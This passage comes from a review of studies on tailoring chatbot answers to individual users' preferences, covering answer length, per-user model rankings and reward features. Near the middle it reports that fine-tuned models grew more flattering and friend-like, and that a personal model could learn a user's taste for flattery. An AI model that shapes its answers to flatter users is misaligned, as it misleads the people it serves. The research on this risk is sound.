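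Kirk and colleagues suggest that the margin was small because people share many preferences and a pooled model can already adapt to users through their prompts. If people who ask about politics tend to want longer answers than people who ask for recipes, the model can learn this without knowing who is asking. The re-analysis of PRISM suggests that the margin was also small because each person's ratings contain too little information about their individual taste. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

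### What remained after adjusting for length

Length was strongly associated with the first choice. Each additional 100 characters, or about 17 English words, multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The two fine-tuned models wrote answers averaging 49 characters longer than the base model's, which at that rate would raise their odds by about 25%. That increase could account for most of the pooled model's advantage and more than half of the personal model's.

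When Kirk and colleagues controlled for answer length in their regressions, the models' advantages and disadvantages shrank substantially. The personal model kept a significant advantage over the base model in first choices, final rankings and ratings, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The prompted model's disadvantage was no longer significant in choices and rankings, so people probably rejected it largely because its answers were short.

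The researchers conclude that personal training offers more than longer text. That is plausible, but the comparison with the base model doesn't separate the effect of personal training from the effect of training on PRISM in general. Comparing the personal and pooled models is more informative. Both averaged 355 characters per answer, so a general preference for length probably doesn't explain the small gap between them. Personal taste in length still might, because a model that wrote 450 characters for one user and 260 for another would also average 355.

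Training also changed the content of the answers. An automated grader rated the fine-tuned models as more specific, but also more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants favored all three traits even when the regression controlled for length. A personal model could therefore learn how much someone's choices favor flattery, along with how much detail they want.

The results come from an 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not optimise the prompts that described participants. They expect prompting to work better with leading models. The two-year gap may also have weakened the personal model. In total, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote in 2023 still applied, but the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Daily users may have become used to different answer lengths without changing what they say they want.

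### Rankings from individual Arena users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared individual users' preferences among models with the overall ranking. Of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users in the dataset, they selected the 115 with at least 25 votes and computed a separate ranking of up to 20 models for each. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which rise or fall after each vote, and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

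Small samples could produce much of this result. Users wrote 59 different prompts on average, so a typical user saw each of the 20 models about six times. A user with the minimum of 25 votes saw each model only two or three times. Suppose all users had the same taste, and a model one standard deviation better than average won 65% of its votes. A ranking based on six votes per model would then have a correlation of about 0.6 with the true ranking, and a ranking based on two or three votes per model would have a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation of 0.43 is therefore consistent with real differences in taste, but doesn't establish them.

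The Bradley–Terry figure is even harder to interpret. If a user has seen a model only twice and it won both times, no finite score fits those votes best, so the ranking of such models depends on how the software handles extreme values. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry scores may be more sensitive to individual preferences than Elo ratings. But both methods used the same votes, and the average Elo correlation would not be 0.43 if users' tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking.

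The researchers report confidence intervals, such as 0.39 to 0.48 for the Elo average. The width of this interval matches what they would get by resampling the 115 users. It measures uncertainty in the average correlation, but not how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from having few votes per user. A better check would split each user's votes in half. If a user's two halves resembled each other more than they resembled other users' halves, that would be evidence of personal taste.

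They also predicted individual users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Compared with using a single average ranking for everyone, this reduced the average error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores. However, they tested this on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, which tends to make results look better than they would be for new users.

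### Learning from a few comparisons

One way to need less data from each person is to learn from everyone which qualities people disagree about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write a person's score for an answer as

r(answer, person) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

The φ values are features of the answer that a network learns from many people's comparisons. The w values are one person's weights on those features. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If one feature measures length, its weight represents how much the user likes or dislikes longer answers, though learned features may not correspond to any quality that has a name.

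Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of people and the number of comparisons per person affect such a reward model's reliability for new users. With a fixed group of people, some uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons each person makes, because the group may not be typical. For a fixed total number of comparisons, their error bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different person. If results vary as much between people as within one person, collecting one comparison from each of 10,000 people makes the main error term about seven times smaller than collecting 100 from each of 100 people.

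This advice applies to learning about the population. A developer still needs several choices from a new user to fit that user's weights. The researchers say a few examples are enough, but for length that depends on how consistently the person chooses.

In the best case, each pair contains the same facts at two lengths, and the developer simply takes whichever length the person chose more often. The chance of identifying the person's preferred length is then:

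| Comparisons | Person follows their preference 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 101 | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Learning which of two answer lengths a person prefers takes about ten comparisons if the preference is strong, and may take a hundred if it is mild. These numbers don't cover learning how strong the preference is or at what length an answer becomes too long. Ordinary pairs of answers also differ in accuracy, layout and tone, so learning from them takes more comparisons. Most users of Chatbot Arena and Showdown have made only a handful.

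A compromise is to group people with similar tastes, because a group has more data than any of its members. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fits a separate model to each reader's judgements of short stories, then groups the readers whose models rely on similar features of the text. But if the individual models are as noisy as the length weights from PRISM, many readers will end up in the wrong group.

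### Taste that changes with the task

A single length weight per person may also be the wrong thing to estimate. In the PRISM re-analysis, length weights varied as much between one person's conversations as between people, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for each. With both kinds of variation included, the shorter answer would have the advantage in about 17% of conversations, whereas 9% of people tend to prefer it overall.

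Some of this variation is predictable. The average length weight was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. For example, someone who writes three paragraphs about a dispute with a landlord probably wants an answer longer than two sentences, even if they usually prefer short ones. Both patterns were common to all participants, so a pooled model can learn them without personal data.

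*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users and found that trying tasks from their own work was among the most common ways they tested a model. When the researchers rewrote coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from that user's point of view, the preferred model sometimes changed. This is only weak evidence about human taste, because no people judged these answers.

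A chatbot that remembers a preference also has to apply it only in the right situations. *Why Bother Me Again?* simulated four users based on characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with preferences such as how much an assistant should explain. In 18 of 56 cases, the same user wanted something different at work and in private life. Assistants that searched past conversations did no better than assistants with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but the assistant then applied preferences where they didn't belong. Real people's preferences may be less clear-cut than these characters', which would make the problem harder.

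### Asking or inferring

Inferring how long someone wants answers to be might take dozens of ordinary conversations, while asking them takes one question. The PRISM results give some support to asking, because requests about length tracked the length weight, and comments were the only personal information that clearly improved prediction. But participants volunteered those comments after reading particular answers. The survey didn't include a direct question about length, so this data doesn't show whether asking beforehand would work as well. Only one of six comparisons between learning from people's ratings and asking for their priorities showed a clear difference. It favoured the ratings, mainly because adding the survey priorities made predictions worse.

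The prompted model's poor performance in PRISM-X is only weak evidence against asking users what they prefer. The descriptions in its prompts covered demographics or summarized many preferences, and its answers were shorter than the others. A request for short or detailed answers, or a verbosity setting, is a much more specific instruction.

People are also more comfortable being asked what they like than having it inferred. On a 100-point scale, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74.2 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. They saw chat history as useful but felt it gave them less control.

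*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes combining comparisons with direct questions by asking people which features mattered as well as which option they prefer. If someone choosing between two mushrooms mentions only spiciness and colour, the method assumes that the other features didn't matter. It then creates training examples in which the unmentioned features change but the choice stays the same. A user who picks a chat answer and says "I chose this one for the cooking time, not the length" would provide as much evidence as several comparisons without an explanation.

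Teaching a reward model to ignore features that people say didn't matter depends on people knowing why they chose. In PRISM, people's stated reasons matched the qualities they perceived but were only weakly related to measured length. A person might sincerely say that length didn't matter, even though the longer answer had seemed more informative because it was longer. The reward model would then learn to ignore a feature that had influenced the choice.

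People's choices sometimes conflict with what they say they want, as when a user asks for short answers but keeps choosing long ones. The short answers may leave out something the user needs, in which case the user was asking for concision and the developer should fix the content before changing the length. Or the long answers may win comparisons but tire the user in daily use. The choices are the same in both cases, so the developer would have to ask the user what, if anything, the short answers were missing.
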